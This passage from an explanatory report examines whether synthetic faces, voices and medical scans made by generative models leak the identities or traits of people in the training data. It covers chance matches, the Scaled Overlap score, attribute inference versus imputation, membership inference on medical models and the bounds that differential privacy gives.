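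A person's exposure depends on their share of the photographs. If the generator drew people in proportion to their photographs, someone with 300 would appear in about 81 of the 17,262 generated faces, above the cut-off of 20 faces, and someone with 20 would appear in about five. Only 18 of the 80 people passed the cut-off, so either the generator did not follow the photographs that closely or the software failed to recognize some of the faces. Adding strangers to the collection lowers everyone's share, but hiding a person with hundreds of pictures takes a great many strangers. Extra photographs of one person work somewhat like the repeated pictures that diffusion models copy.

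Longer training also increased exposure. StyleGAN's picture quality stopped improving after about 17,000 training iterations, but the precision of the test kept rising. Webster and colleagues therefore recommended stopping training at that point, along with including more people in the dataset and evening out the number of photographs per person.

A frequent name shows that the generator tends to produce that person's features, but not that any single face could be mistaken for them. The largest training set also had only 320,000 photographs, so these experiments can't show how exposed an actor with thousands of pictures would be in a collection of billions.

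### Comparing every pair

Developers of face recognition systems increasingly train them on synthetic faces, partly to avoid using people's photographs without consent. Synthetic faces that match real people would undermine that aim. In *Unveiling Synthetic Faces*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024) checked six synthetic face datasets for such matches: two generated by GANs, three by diffusion models, and one by a combination of the two.

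The researchers compared every synthetic image with every photograph used to train its generator, except that for the combined collection they used only the GAN's training photographs. For DCFace, one of the diffusion collections, that meant comparing about half a million synthetic images with about as many training photographs, or some 250 billion pairs. They ranked the pairs by similarity and inspected the 1,500 closest in each collection by eye.

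All six collections contained faces that the observers unanimously judged to be someone in the training set. In DCFace, the observers easily found such faces among the 100 closest pairs, and some were nearly identical to the original photograph. In the other collections, the pose or lighting often differed but the person looked the same, which is closer to a partial likeness. DCFace had already been filtered to remove images that scored too close to a training photograph, so this kind of filter evidently misses some matches.

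The evidence that some generated faces match people in the training set is much stronger than the evidence of how common such matches are. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel published examples but no count. They reported that nearly every synthetic image matched at least one training photograph at a false match rate of 0.01%, but they declined to call all of these leaks because many of the closest pairs did not look like real matches to people. Some pairs showed young children, who are hard for both face-matching software and people to tell apart, some included an image with no face, and others looked like two different people. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel also did not compare the synthetic images with photographs outside the generators' training data, although Borsukiewicz and colleagues found matches with such photographs too.

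*Beyond Real Faces* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers as Borsukiewicz's, looked for the closest match between each available synthetic collection and CASIA-WebFace. Leakage seemed most apparent in IDNet and IDiff-Face. That is easy to understand for IDNet, whose generator had trained on CASIA-WebFace, but IDiff-Face's generator had trained on FFHQ. The researchers thought it very likely that the same people appear in several real collections, which would explain the match. The resemblance might also be a coincidence or come from identity-space leakage from the 5.8 million other photographs used to train the face recognition system IDiff-Face uses, and a similarity score can't distinguish these three explanations.

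### Tracing a face to its sources

A person in the training set who suspects that a generated face draws on her photographs would want to know which photographs the generator used. In *SynthProv* (2024), Singh, Bhatia and colleagues tried to identify the source photographs for faces generated by StyleGAN2, with FFHQ and with CelebA-HQ, a set of 30,000 celebrity portraits.

They first make a composite by averaging the internal codes of two to six generated faces, the "parents", and generating a face from the average. They then add as many as ten other generated faces that are closer to the composite than any parent is, according to a matcher. For each of these faces, they measure two distances to every training photograph: the matcher's distance, and the distance between internal codes, ignoring a direction along which a face changes but remains the same person. They multiply the two distances,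 average the products over the group of faces, and list the five photographs with the lowest averages, which they call the "leaking reals".

Two of their results look like evidence of leakage. First, composites fell inside the neighbourhoods of more real FFHQ faces than ordinary generated faces did, with density scores of 5.20 and 3.13 respectively when measured with ArcFace. The pattern was the same with the other matcher and in the other collection. Second, composites were closer to their leaking real faces than composites of real people were to the people used to make them.

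Neither result settles much. In the first, averaging codes pulls them toward w̄, as truncation does. The average of four independent codes typically lies half as far from w̄ as a single code, the same as setting ψ to 0.5, and real faces are probably packed more densely there. In the second, the leaking reals are the five best fits out of 30,000 or 70,000 photographs, while the parents of a real composite are a few chosen at random, so the best fits would probably be closer even if the generator had never seen them.

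The method also returns five photographs for any face, however poor the fit, and Singh and colleagues did not test it on a case where they knew the right answer. A researcher could do so by removing a person's photographs, retraining the generator and checking whether the traced face changes. Using the method requires both the generator and its training photographs, and Qihai, the model who suspects that an AI system blended her face into drama characters, has neither.

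In 2026, Borsukiewicz and colleagues used a simpler check to see whether synthetic faces draw on one person or several. For each synthetic image, they found the ten most similar photographs and counted how many different people were in them. Nearly everyone in CASIA-WebFace has at least ten photographs, so a face taken from one person could fill the list with that person's pictures. The lists usually contained six to eight people. In most collections, one person dominated the list for fewer than 5% of images. The share was highest for SFace2 (6.6%) and IDNet (5.6%), both trained on CASIA-WebFace.

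Borsukiewicz and colleagues conclude that most synthetic faces draw on several real people, which fits the patch-by-patch blending predicted by theory for some diffusion models. But the matcher always returns ten photographs, so even a face that resembled nobody in particular would get a mixed list. The small group of faces whose lists are dominated by one person is more informative, and a training subject would have the best chance of finding herself there.

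### Voices

Researchers have published much less on whether invented voices match training speakers, and most of that work comes from people who build voice generators and want to show that the invented voices are new.

*Speaker Generation* (Stanton, Shannon and colleagues, 2021) presented Google's TacoSpawn, which makes voices that belong to nobody. It learns a list of numbers for each training speaker, works out how these lists are distributed, and samples new ones. To check for copying, the researchers compared the distance from each invented voice to the nearest training speaker with the distance from each training speaker to the nearest other training speaker. If the system mostly replayed its training speakers, the first distance would be much smaller.

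The two medians were almost identical. Both were 0.41 in a public collection with 1,230 speakers and 0.24 in a company collection with 1,100 speakers, and they were 0.18 and 0.17 in a larger company collection. This design is better than Tinsley and colleagues' because it uses nearest neighbours and has a natural baseline. Its weakness is that the median would barely change if one invented voice in 20 were a clone.

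Two later papers used the same kind of measure. *VoiceLens* (2023) reported results similar to TacoSpawn's. *PromptSpeaker* (2023), which generates voices from written descriptions, concluded that its voices were probably new, but it tested only 20 descriptions.

People may hear a likeness that these distances miss. In *VoxGenesis*, Lin, He and colleagues (2024) used software to find the three recordings most similar to each invented voice, then asked 20 listeners whether the speaker was the same. A score of 0 meant unlikely and 1 meant very likely. Real speech, included for reference, scored 0.22. Four versions of the researchers' system scored between 0.28 and 0.38, and a TacoSpawn model scored 0.59.

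That is a poor result for TacoSpawn, whose invented voices had seemed no closer to its training speakers than those speakers were to each other. But Lin and colleagues were promoting a rival system, and they had trained both on a different version of the public recordings. They also found TacoSpawn's voices more neutral in tone, which might make them easier to mistake for someone else's. Still, all five systems scored above real speech. If the score for real speech is a fair measure of chance resemblance, the invented voices sounded to listeners at least a little more like the training speakers than chance would explain.

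In *Hearing the Whispers*, the closest counterpart to Webster and colleagues' test, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether someone who suspects that a company used their voice could find out from outside the company. They fine-tuned three speech generators, meaning that they trained the existing models further on a smaller set of recordings. The tester gives the generator a recording of the person and its transcript, and has it speak the same words. Software then compares the result with the original. A generator that has trained on the speaker tends to reproduce the voice more faithfully.

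Cai and colleagues measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen training speaker scores higher than a randomly chosen outsider. Guessing gives 0.5. With three recordings per person, the AUC ranged from 0.84 to nearly 1, depending on the generator and the recordings. For one generator, CosyVoice2, the test identified 85% of the training speakers while wrongly flagging 1% of outsiders. With seven to nine recordings per person, the test was nearly perfect. Training with differential privacy lowered the AUC to between 0.52 and 0.54 but somewhat reduced speech quality.

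These figures come from favourable conditions. Each generator was fine-tuned on thousands of recordings from fewer than 50 speakers, and Webster and colleagues' results suggest that detection gets much harder as the number of people grows. The tester also supplies the person's own voice, so a faithful imitation doesn't show whether an ordinary user would hear it. The test can't be run on a product that offers only a fixed menu of voices, because the tester can't upload a recording.

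## How many of those matches are coincidence?

Some strangers look alike, so a few generated faces will match people in the training set even if nothing has leaked. The false match rate gives a first estimate of how many. At the 0.1% rate used for border control, a matcher wrongly matches one in every 1,000 pairs of strangers. FFHQ contains 70,000 photographs of different people, so comparing one generated face with all of them should produce about 70,000 × 0.001 = 70 matches by chance.

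A stricter threshold lowers this number. If the false match rate is f and there are N strangers, the chance of at least one match is

1 − (1 − f)^N.

For a rate of one in a million and 70,000 strangers, that is about 7%.

Phones already use rates this low. Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology* puts the chance that a random person could unlock someone's iPhone at less than one in a million. But a phone compares each face only with its owner's, while an audit for leakage makes billions of comparisons. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel compared some 250 billion pairs when they checked the DCFace collection. A rate of one in a million would produce about 250,000 chance matches there. At a rate of 0.01%, each synthetic face checked against 70,000 training photographs should get about seven chance matches, and 99.9% of the faces should get at least one, so a match at that rate is not by itself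 a sign of leakage.

If Anna searches for herself among a million generated faces with a false match rate of one in a million, she has a 63% chance of finding at least one match, even if no generator ever used her photograph. As companies generate more faces, more people will find one that looks like them.

### Why real faces don't follow the formula

The formula for the chance of at least one match assumes that comparisons are independent, so that a match with one photograph does not make a match with another more likely. Both calculations assume that the false match rate is the same for everyone.

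The first assumption fails for relatives. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, tested matchers on 698 pairs of twins for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They set thresholds at which one in 10,000 pairs of same-sex strangers would match. At those thresholds, five of the most accurate matchers matched identical twins to each other at least 99.5% of the time and same-sex fraternal twins 78–85% of the time. A generated face that matches Anna would therefore probably match her identical twin too.

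Matches also come in clusters because CASIA-WebFace has about 47 photographs per person. This leaves the average number of matches per face unchanged but concentrates them on fewer faces. If the average is 0.07 matches per face and they come in groups of ten, only 0.7% of faces have any match, rather than 7%.

The false match rate also varies between groups of people. *Face Recognition*, a set of NIST slides (Grother, 2026), gives rates for men aged 20 to 35 with one matcher at a fixed threshold. The matcher wrongly matched about one in 24,000 pairs of men born in Poland and one in 1,550 pairs born in Ghana. Compared with 70,000 men of his own age group and birthplace, a Polish man would get about three chance matches and a Ghanaian man about 45. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false matches come mainly from similar facial anatomy, even in excellent photographs, and that a matcher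 may do worse with groups that are under-represented in its training photographs. A generator that treated both groups alike could therefore seem to leak the faces of Ghanaian men more often than those of Polish men.

Apple warns that Face ID's error rate is also higher for children under 13, who often appear among the closest pairs in leakage audits.

### Matches with photographs the generator never used

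One way to measure coincidence is to compare generated faces with people whose photographs the generator did not train on. In October 2026, Borsukiewicz and colleagues did this with nine synthetic collections and four real ones. For each synthetic picture, they found the closest photograph in each real collection, then counted how many of these pairs scored above the 0.1% threshold. They did this with each of five matchers and with the average of all five. The table gives the percentage of synthetic pictures with a match for four of the 36 combinations of synthetic and real collections.

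| Synthetic and real collection | Did the generator train on the real one? | IResNet18 | TransFace | EdgeFace | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynFace, CASIA-WebFace | No | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| CemiFace, FFHQ | No | 1.2 | 84.4 | 98.5 | 25.1 |
| SynFace, FFHQ | Yes | 9.1 | 98.7 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| HyperFace, CelebA | Yes | 0.3 | 57.4 | 97.4 | 8.8 |

At least 99.9% of the pictures in every synthetic collection had a match in CASIA-WebFace and in WebFace4M, a collection of 4.2 million celebrity photographs, whether or not the generator had trained on them. Borsukiewicz and colleagues call matches with collections the generator had not trained on "phantom leakage". By the chance calculation, each face should have almost 500 matches among CASIA-WebFace's 494,000 photographs, so these matches are expected.

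The choice of matcher can also reverse the conclusion. HyperFace seems to leak almost nobody from CelebA with IResNet18 as the matcher (0.3%) and almost everyone with EdgeFace (97.4%). The chance calculation also predicts that practically every CemiFace picture should match someone in FFHQ, but only 1.2% did with IResNet18. If those matches were spread evenly, the actual false match rate would be about one in six million, not one in 1,000. The researchers had set the threshold using pairs of strangers from another collection, Labeled Faces in the Wild, and a rate measured on one collection evidently doesn't always hold for another.

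Some phantom leakage could be real but indirect leakage, because the same celebrities appear in several datasets. According to *Beyond Real Faces* (*npj Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), Vec2Face never trained directly on CASIA-WebFace but relied on a model trained on Glint360K, which includes CASIA-WebFace images. SynFace's 100% is much harder to explain this way, because its generator trained on FFHQ, which came from Flickr, while CASIA-WebFace came from the film database IMDb.

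*Beyond Real Faces* also includes a case where leakage from scraped photographs is very unlikely. Microsoft made the faces in DigiFace-1M with computer graphics, using 511 head scans of consenting people. A few still scored unusually high against CASIA-WebFace, and the closest pairs involved misshapen images. One photograph of a person in a face mask was also among the closest matches for seven synthetic collections. The researchers suspected a bias in the matcher, which is more plausible than seven generators all copying the same masked person.

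### Scaled Overlap

Borsukiewicz and colleagues proposed a score that compares synthetic faces with the natural resemblance between strangers, so it needs no threshold. They adapted it from *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2020), which tests whether a model's outputs are closer to its training data than new real examples are. Developers of face generators usually train on their whole collection of photographs, which leaves no new ones for the comparison, so the researchers used the other people in the collection instead.

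For every synthetic face, they find the most similar real face and record the score. For every real face, they find the most similar face of a different person in the same collection and record that score too. Scaled Overlap is then

SO = 100 × ∫ f_S(x) F_R(x) dx,

where the integral runs over all scores x from −1 to 1. Here f_S(x) measures how common the score x is among the synthetic faces, and F_R(x) is the share of real faces whose closest stranger scores below x. In other words, SO is the percentage chance that a randomly chosen synthetic face is closer to its nearest real person than a randomly chosen real face is to its nearest stranger.

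Suppose three real faces score 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50 against their closest strangers, and three synthetic faces score 0.35, 0.45 and 0.60 against their closest real people. There are nine ways to pair a synthetic score with a real one. The 0.35 is higher than one of the real scores, the 0.45 is higher than two, and the 0.60 is higher than all three. The synthetic score is therefore higher in six of the nine pairs, or about 67%, so SO is 67.

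If the synthetic faces were simply new strangers, both sets of scores would follow the same distribution. Either score in a pair would be equally likely to be higher, so SO would be 50. A larger real collection contains closer look-alikes for synthetic and real faces alike, so its size has little effect on SO.

But errors in the real data raise the baseline. When a collection lists one person under two names, the software counts two photographs of that person as very similar strangers. Grother cites such labelling errors, along with twins and siblings, as causes of high scores between supposedly different people. Borsukiewicz and colleagues therefore recommend setting the score limit slightly below 50.

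### Three collections above 50

The researchers calculated SO for single pictures and for people. A synthetic "person" is a set of pictures that the developers meant to show the same invented individual. To compare people, the researchers averaged the embeddings of each person's pictures.

| Synthetic collection | Real collection | SO, single pictures | SO, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| CemiFace | WebFace4M | 53.7 | 93.3 |
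| SFace2 | CASIA-WebFace | 29.7 | 68.5 |
| IDNet | CASIA-WebFace | 26.1 | 57.1 |
| IDiff-Face | WebFace4M (not used) | 26.8 | 47.6 |
| HyperFace | WebFace4M | 14.7 | 14.2 |

Only CemiFace, SFace2 and IDNet scored above 50 for people, each against a real collection that was used to produce it. The other 33 comparisons gave lower scores. Borsukiewicz and colleagues call the scores above 50 direct evidence of leakage.

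The evidence is weakest for IDNet, because its 57.1 is not far above the 47.6 that IDiff-Face scored against photographs its developers never used. But a second test strengthens it. For each real person, the researchers ranked the ten closest synthetic people and the ten closest real strangers, then compared the two lists rank by rank. On average, IDNet's and SFace2's synthetic people were closer than the real strangers at all ten ranks. For CemiFace, the average gap in similarity at the first rank was more than 0.2.

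These results partly overturn the group's earlier work. *Beyond Real Faces* found the clearest signs of leakage in IDNet and IDiff-Face, but in the new results IDiff-Face scored only 38.8 against FFHQ, its generator's training photographs. The earlier paper also reported only a few suspicious pictures in CemiFace, because it compared every synthetic collection with CASIA-WebFace alone. CemiFace scored 44.4 against that collection but very high against WebFace4M, which was used to train the face recognition system that supplied CemiFace's identities. In CemiFace, more leaked through the conditioning than from the generator's own training pictures.

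The score may not show whether a synthetic collection used CelebA. HyperFace and Digi2Real both used CelebA photographs but scored only 0.0 and 0.1 against it. The highest score against CelebA was 2.3, for SFace2, which had not used it. The researchers interpret such differences as a sign that some real collections influence a generator much more than others. But all nine synthetic collections scored so low against CelebA that the scores cannot distinguish the two that used it from the seven that did not.

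### The real photographs in CemiFace

Borsukiewicz and colleagues inspected CemiFace's closest matches and found real photographs. Each synthetic person in the collection has 55 pictures, and the last five were copies of one real photograph used for conditioning. CemiFace follows DCFace in repeating a picture five times, but DCFace repeats a generated picture.

The researchers removed these copies and recalculated SO, which came to 89 for people and 49 for single pictures (printed as 0.89 and 0.49). The score of 49 fits the original 53.7 for single pictures. Generated pictures make up ten-elevenths of the collection, so if they score 49 and the copies score 100, the whole collection should score 53.6.

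A single picture generated by CemiFace is about as close to a real person as strangers are to each other, but the average of its pictures of one invented person is much closer. Averaging cancels out pose and lighting and leaves the features that the pictures share, which in CemiFace often resemble those of a particular real person. The heroine of an AI drama appears in thousands of frames, so a resemblance that looks like coincidence in any one frame might be much clearer across the whole series.

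In most collections, though, the ten real photographs closest to a typical synthetic face showed six to eight different people. This test was less able to detect a concentration on one person in WebFace4M than in CASIA-WebFace, because only 56% of the people in WebFace4M have at least ten photographs. One person can also dominate the ten closest photographs by chance, since someone who happens to look like a synthetic face will probably look like it in most of their photographs. Synthetic faces whose closest photographs are dominated by one person make up only a small share of IDNet and SFace2, but they still number about 59,000 images in IDNet and 69,000 in SFace2.

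### What the score means for one person

Anna can't tell from a collection's SO whether a particular face resembles her by coincidence. Suppose a synthetic collection behaves exactly like a crowd of new strangers and has as many faces as the real collection. Then the face closest to Anna is as likely to be synthetic as real. Even though nothing leaked, half of all training subjects would find a synthetic face that resembles them more than any real stranger does. With ten synthetic faces for every real one, ten in eleven subjects would find one.

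A low score does not rule out leakage either. The researchers tested SO by mixing real photographs into 100,000 HyperFace pictures, and it rose in a straight line with their share p:

SO(p) = (1 − p) × SO_synthetic + p × SO_leaked.

Suppose 5% of the pictures show real training subjects and score 100, and the rest score 14.7, as HyperFace did against WebFace4M. The collection then scores 0.95 × 14.7 + 0.05 × 100 = 19. That is far below 50, even though 5,000 of the pictures show real training subjects.

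*Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2023) demonstrates the same problem with artificial data, using a model that copied some training examples and generated samples too far from the rest. The two errors averaged out over the whole data set, which made the copying hard to detect with the 2020 test that SO is based on. That test can also be run on separate regions of the data, but it may still miss copying spread across regions of a complicated shape.

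To find individual cases, Borsukiewicz and colleagues still recommend comparing pictures directly, checking the closest ones by eye, and using several matchers. These comparisons require the real photographs, and many recent generators build on models such as Stable Diffusion, whose developers often do not disclose their training data. Someone in Anna's position would first have to find out whether any of the training data came from a collection that includes her.

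### Tracing a system to its source collection

In *Have I Seen You?*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) studied face recognition systems trained on synthetic faces. They tried to tell from the systems' embeddings which synthetic collection each had used and which real photographs that collection was derived from. Training pushes the embeddings of different people apart, and they assumed that this works best for the people in the training data. They took 500 people from each candidate collection, averaged their embeddings, and measured how similar 500 others were to that average. An unusually low similarity suggests that the system trained on that collection.

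The test identified the right synthetic collection for all eleven systems, each trained on a different one. It was much less reliable at identifying the real photographs used to make the synthetic ones. Among seven real collections, the one with the lowest score was a true source in six of the eleven cases.

The result is weak evidence that a real collection leaves a recognizable trace in a system trained on synthetic faces. Picking at random from the seven collections would be right in fewer than two cases on average, but none of the generators had used five of them, and every generator had trained on FFHQ, CASIA-WebFace or both. Someone who knew this could toss a coin between those two and also expect six correct answers, and someone who always guessed FFHQ would get seven.

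Even a perfect version of the test would identify collections rather than people. The researchers suggest combining it with a search for the closest pairs to recover real identities from a recognition system, but the main problem with that search is chance matches.

### Removing the closest matches

If a few generated faces look too much like real people, a developer could delete them. In *HyperFace*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024) tested whether this would make the remaining pictures less useful for training. They compared their synthetic pictures with all the photographs in FFHQ, found the 200 closest pairs and removed the synthetic picture in each. They did the same separately with CASIA-WebFace, then trained a face recognition system on each cleaned collection.

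Accuracy hardly changed. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, where the system must decide whether two photographs show the same person, accuracy went from 98.67% to 98.77% after the FFHQ removal and to 98.52% after the CASIA-WebFace removal. On AgeDB, where the photographs are 30 years apart, it went from 87.07% to 86.67% and 87.00%, respectively.

This is encouraging for developers, because deleting the most suspicious pictures barely reduced accuracy. But 200 pictures are about 0.03% of the 640,000, so a large effect would have been surprising. The experiment measured only accuracy and did not check whether the remaining pictures still resembled real people. The removed pictures were also not clear cases of leakage. The closest FFHQ pairs showed children, and the researchers found it difficult to conclude that anyone's identity had leaked even in the closest pairs of adults.

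A developer who wanted to remove every leak would have to choose a cut-off. At the 0.1% threshold, a filter based on CASIA-WebFace would delete practically every picture in all nine collections that Borsukiewicz and colleagues tested. A much stricter threshold would remove only the most extreme cases, and different matchers would pick out different ones. Vec2Face's developers discarded the 0.4% of their pictures that overlapped with real people, but *Beyond Real Faces* still found unusually close matches in the collection.

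Filtering single pictures would also do little about a case like CemiFace. After the real photographs were gone, its individual pictures were no closer to real people than strangers are, so a filter that checks one picture at a time would have no reason to reject most of them. A developer would have to compare the average of each invented person's pictures with the average of each real person's, and delete all the pictures of any invented person whose average was too close to a real person's.

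## Can a model reveal a single trait of someone it was trained on?

A model can reveal that a person has an illness or belongs to an ethnic group without producing a face like theirs. Attribute-level leakage occurs when a model reveals more about one such trait of a person in its training data than someone could guess without that person's data. Researchers measure this by comparing two models that differ only in whether their training data include the person.

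Suppose a hospital trains a model on patient records, and an insurer who knows Anna's age, weight and postcode uses it to guess whether she has diabetes. The insurer does the same for 10,000 patients. Its guesses are right 80% of the time when the model was trained without the patient's record, and 82% of the time when the record was included. The 80% comes from imputation, which means guessing someone's missing trait from patterns in other people's data. The other two percentage points, or 200 more correct guesses, are leakage from the patients' own records.

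An average gain of two points can reflect very different risks. The insurer might have become slightly better at guessing everyone's diagnosis. Or the model might have memorized the records of 1,000 patients, fully exposing their diagnoses, and added nothing for the other 9,000. Average accuracy would be 82% in that case too (0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 80%).

### When a correct guess is not a leak

*Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, 2021) defended the US Census Bureau's plan to protect the 2020 census with differential privacy. It responded to a working paper that had predicted the ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names, addresses and census statistics. The predictions were about as accurate with the protected statistics as with the 2010 census data, and the working paper concluded that the new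 system might not protect everyone's privacy.

Bun and colleagues replied that anyone who knows smoking causes cancer can conclude that Mr. S, a 40-year-old smoker, has a raised risk. Researchers established the link before he was born, so it can't have come from his records. To call the conclusion a violation of his privacy would be "to define science to be a privacy attack". They argued that the same goes for the voters. A voter who moves across the country may get a different prediction, because the prediction depends on name and address, not on the voter's census answers.

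Comparing two models leads to the same conclusion. The inference about Mr. S would be just as strong if researchers had left him out of every study, so nothing leaked from his data.

The main objection is that such inferences can expose people anyway. An insurer could charge Mr. S more without ever seeing his medical file. The link between smoking and cancer is public, but the patterns in a hospital's private records may not be. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) argues that releasing a model is a privacy risk if it lets outsiders make inferences they could not make before. The paper adds that someone harmed by an inference has no reason to care where it came from. The source does affect what the person can do about it, because Anna can prevent leakage, but not imputation, by keeping her record out of the training data. Whether an inference can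 wrong someone it never harmed is a separate question.

### Is it all imputation?

Early demonstrations did not separate leakage from imputation. In 2014, Matthew Fredrikson and colleagues used a model for choosing doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, to try to infer a trait missing from a patient's record. They ran the model with each possible value of the trait, then chose a value based on how common it was among patients and how close the model's prediction came to the known outcome.

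In 2015 Fredrikson and colleagues applied a related method, model inversion, to face recognition. The attacker starts with a name and searches for the picture that the system most confidently assigns to it. A system that never trained on Anna has no entry for her, so a recovered picture that looks like her would be leakage. The picture need not match any one photograph, because the search favors features that distinguish Anna from the other people in the system.

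Jayaraman and Evans tested whether an attacker can use a model to learn anything about personal records that they couldn't guess without it. They trained small neural networks on 50,000 records from Texas hospitals and 50,000 from the US census. When race was missing from a census record, always guessing the most common race was right 78% of the time, compared with 82% for imputation without the model and 83% for the best attack that used the model's answers.

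An attacker can get high overall accuracy by guessing that everyone belongs to the majority, so Jayaraman and Evans also had each attacker pick the 100 hospital patients most likely to be Hispanic. Random picks would be right about 28% of the time, because that is the share of patients who were Hispanic. The table gives the percentage of correct picks by the number of similar records the attacker already had.

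| What the attacker used | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation only | 62 | 39 | 24 |
| Imputation and the model's answers | 60 | 42 | 33 |
| Imputation and the network's internal activity | 64 | 51 | 50 |

An attacker who already had 5,000 records learned almost nothing more from the model. With only 50 records, an attacker who could look inside the network doubled their success rate, but this came from what the model had learned about hospital patients in general. Jayaraman and Evans removed the roughly 39 most exposed patients from the training data and retrained the model. About 23 of them were still exposed, and about 11 others had become exposed. An attack on the census model, which was trained with differential privacy, picked out Asian people about equally well whether their records were in the training data (88%) or not (89%).

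This is good evidence that attacks on such models mostly do imputation. It is weaker evidence about image generators, which are far larger and can store more details of individual people. Imputation also cannot recover a trait that appears in only one training picture. *Neural networks memorise personal information from one sample* examines this case, using the example of a patient's name that a hospital failed to remove from an X-ray. A model trained without that picture could not have learned the name, so any trace of it is leakage.

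### When being in the data is the trait

Sometimes learning that someone's record is in a training set reveals an illness. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that uses routine blood tests to predict how well immunotherapy will work against cancer. Everyone in its training data has cancer, so anyone who finds out that a person's record is there learns that the person has cancer. Webster and colleagues raised a similar concern about generators when they tested whether particular people's faces were in a training set.

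The usual test works because models tend to be slightly more confident about records they trained on. An attacker submits Anna's record and compares the model's confidence with that of a similar model that was not trained on it. Knolle and colleagues measured how well this works for each patient, using seven medical datasets that included X-rays, skin photographs and emergency department records. For each dataset they trained 200 models on random selections of patients, so that every patient's data went into some models and not others.

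They scored each patient by AUC, here the chance that a model trained on the patient's record is more confident about it than a model trained without it. Across all patients, the attacks did little better than guessing. But in every dataset they worked almost perfectly on a small group of patients, similar to the memorized patients in the diabetes example.

The number of patients this exposed depended on the model. In the dataset of skin photographs, no patient had an AUC of 0.95 or more with a small network, but one in ten did with a much larger one. Patients from small groups were also more exposed. Among the most exposed 1% of emergency department records, patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, appeared more than twice as often as in the whole dataset. In a mammography dataset, images with findings that suggested cancer appeared nearly 13 times as often.

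The attacker usually needs the patient's record to run this test, which limits who could do it. In the emergency data, though, some patients were still exposed to an attacker who knew only basic facts such as age, sex, main complaint and vital signs. The models tested made diagnoses, not images, and Knolle told Physics World (*Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*) that the next step is to study generative models.

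### Generators that copy patients

Medical researchers hope to share synthetic scans because patients' privacy often prevents them from releasing real ones. In *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024) tested whether synthetic scans copy those of real patients. They trained diffusion models on four collections of scans, generated as many scans as each training set contained, and used software to search for copies, including rotated or flipped ones. The table gives the results for one of the two generator designs they tested.

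| Scans | Number in training | Training scans copied | Generated scans that were copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart arteries (CT) | 242 | 40.5% | 83.1% |
| Knee (MRI) | 904 | 48.2% | 87.4% |
| Brain (MRI) | 1,000 | 30.8% | 51.0% |
| X-rays | 10,000 | 32.6% | 54.5% |

Dar and colleagues had a baseline for coincidental matches, which many audits of generated faces lack. For each training scan, they also found the most similar real scan that the generator had not trained on. They set the similarity cut-off for a copy so that only 5% of training scans had an unused real scan above it. The X-ray test had equal numbers of generated and unused real scans, so coincidence should account for matches to about 5% of training scans, far below the 32.6% they found.

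The generated knee and heart scans outnumbered the unused real ones by about four to one, which allows more coincidental matches. Coincidence could then account for up to about 19%, still less than half the observed figure. A person who checked 100 pairs by eye for each model mostly agreed with the software.

Copying also depends on the type of scan. Raters in *RELICT-NI*, a study of brain scans, judged 90% of generated head CTs to be replicas of training scans, but only 10% of generated scans of blood vessels. The vessel scans often resembled training scans in where the vessels ran and branched, which is the medical equivalent of a partial likeness. Software that compared whole pictures was worse at finding such matches than software that compared the vessels alone.

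A copied scan shows a patient's anatomy and perhaps a disease, but not the patient's name. Someone who already has another scan of the same person could link the two. *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature* concludes that software can match a person's chest X-rays much as it matches fingerprints. If the generator was trained only on patients with one disease, the match would reveal that disease even if the scan didn't show it.

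Models may copy most from the datasets that reveal the most about the people in them. *A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging* (2026) reports that diffusion models trained on smaller medical datasets reproduced their training images instead of generating new ones. A dataset of patients with a rare disease is necessarily small, and being in it reveals a great deal about a patient.

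Removing names does not solve the problem and can even contribute to it. *The Devil is in the Prompts* (2025) studied the reports that accompany a widely used collection of chest X-rays. The text fragments left by removing personal details contributed more to memorization than any other part of the reports.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much a model can differ because of one person's data. Zareian Jahromi, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Picture the Epsilon*, give the standard definition, which for a model trained with or without Anna's data becomes

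P(with Anna, the result is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(without Anna, the result is in S) + δ.

This must hold for every set S of possible results and for every person in Anna's place, and it must still hold when "with" and "without" are swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. The δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for failure, which Knolle and colleagues set to one divided by the number of records. The calculations below leave out δ.

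The definition limits what anyone can learn about whether Anna is in the data. Studying the model can multiply the odds that she is by at most e^ε. If an attacker starts out thinking that it is as likely as not, the odds are 1 to 1 and can rise to at most e^ε to 1, which is a probability of

e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

At ε = 1 this is 2.718 / 3.718, or about 73%. At ε = 8 it is 2,981 / 2,982, or about 99.97%. The table also includes an attacker who initially thinks there is a 1% chance.

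| ε | Highest probability, starting from 50% | Highest probability, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 96.8% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.6% |

These are upper bounds, and real attacks may fall far short of them. But at ε = 8 the bound no longer rules out an attacker becoming nearly certain, so anyone who relies on such a model is trusting that no good attack exists.

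The same reasoning applies to Anna's diabetes. Without her record, the insurer is wrong about her 20% of the time, and differential privacy allows that error to shrink by at most a factor of e^ε. At ε = 1 the error could fall to 7.4%, so the insurer could be right up to 92.6% of the time. Guaranteeing a gain of no more than two points would take an ε of about 0.1, which limits the insurer's accuracy to 81.9%. No value of ε would lower the 80%, because the insurer can reach it without Anna's record. This explains why differential privacy did not stop the inferences that Jayaraman and Evans tested.

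### One person, many pictures

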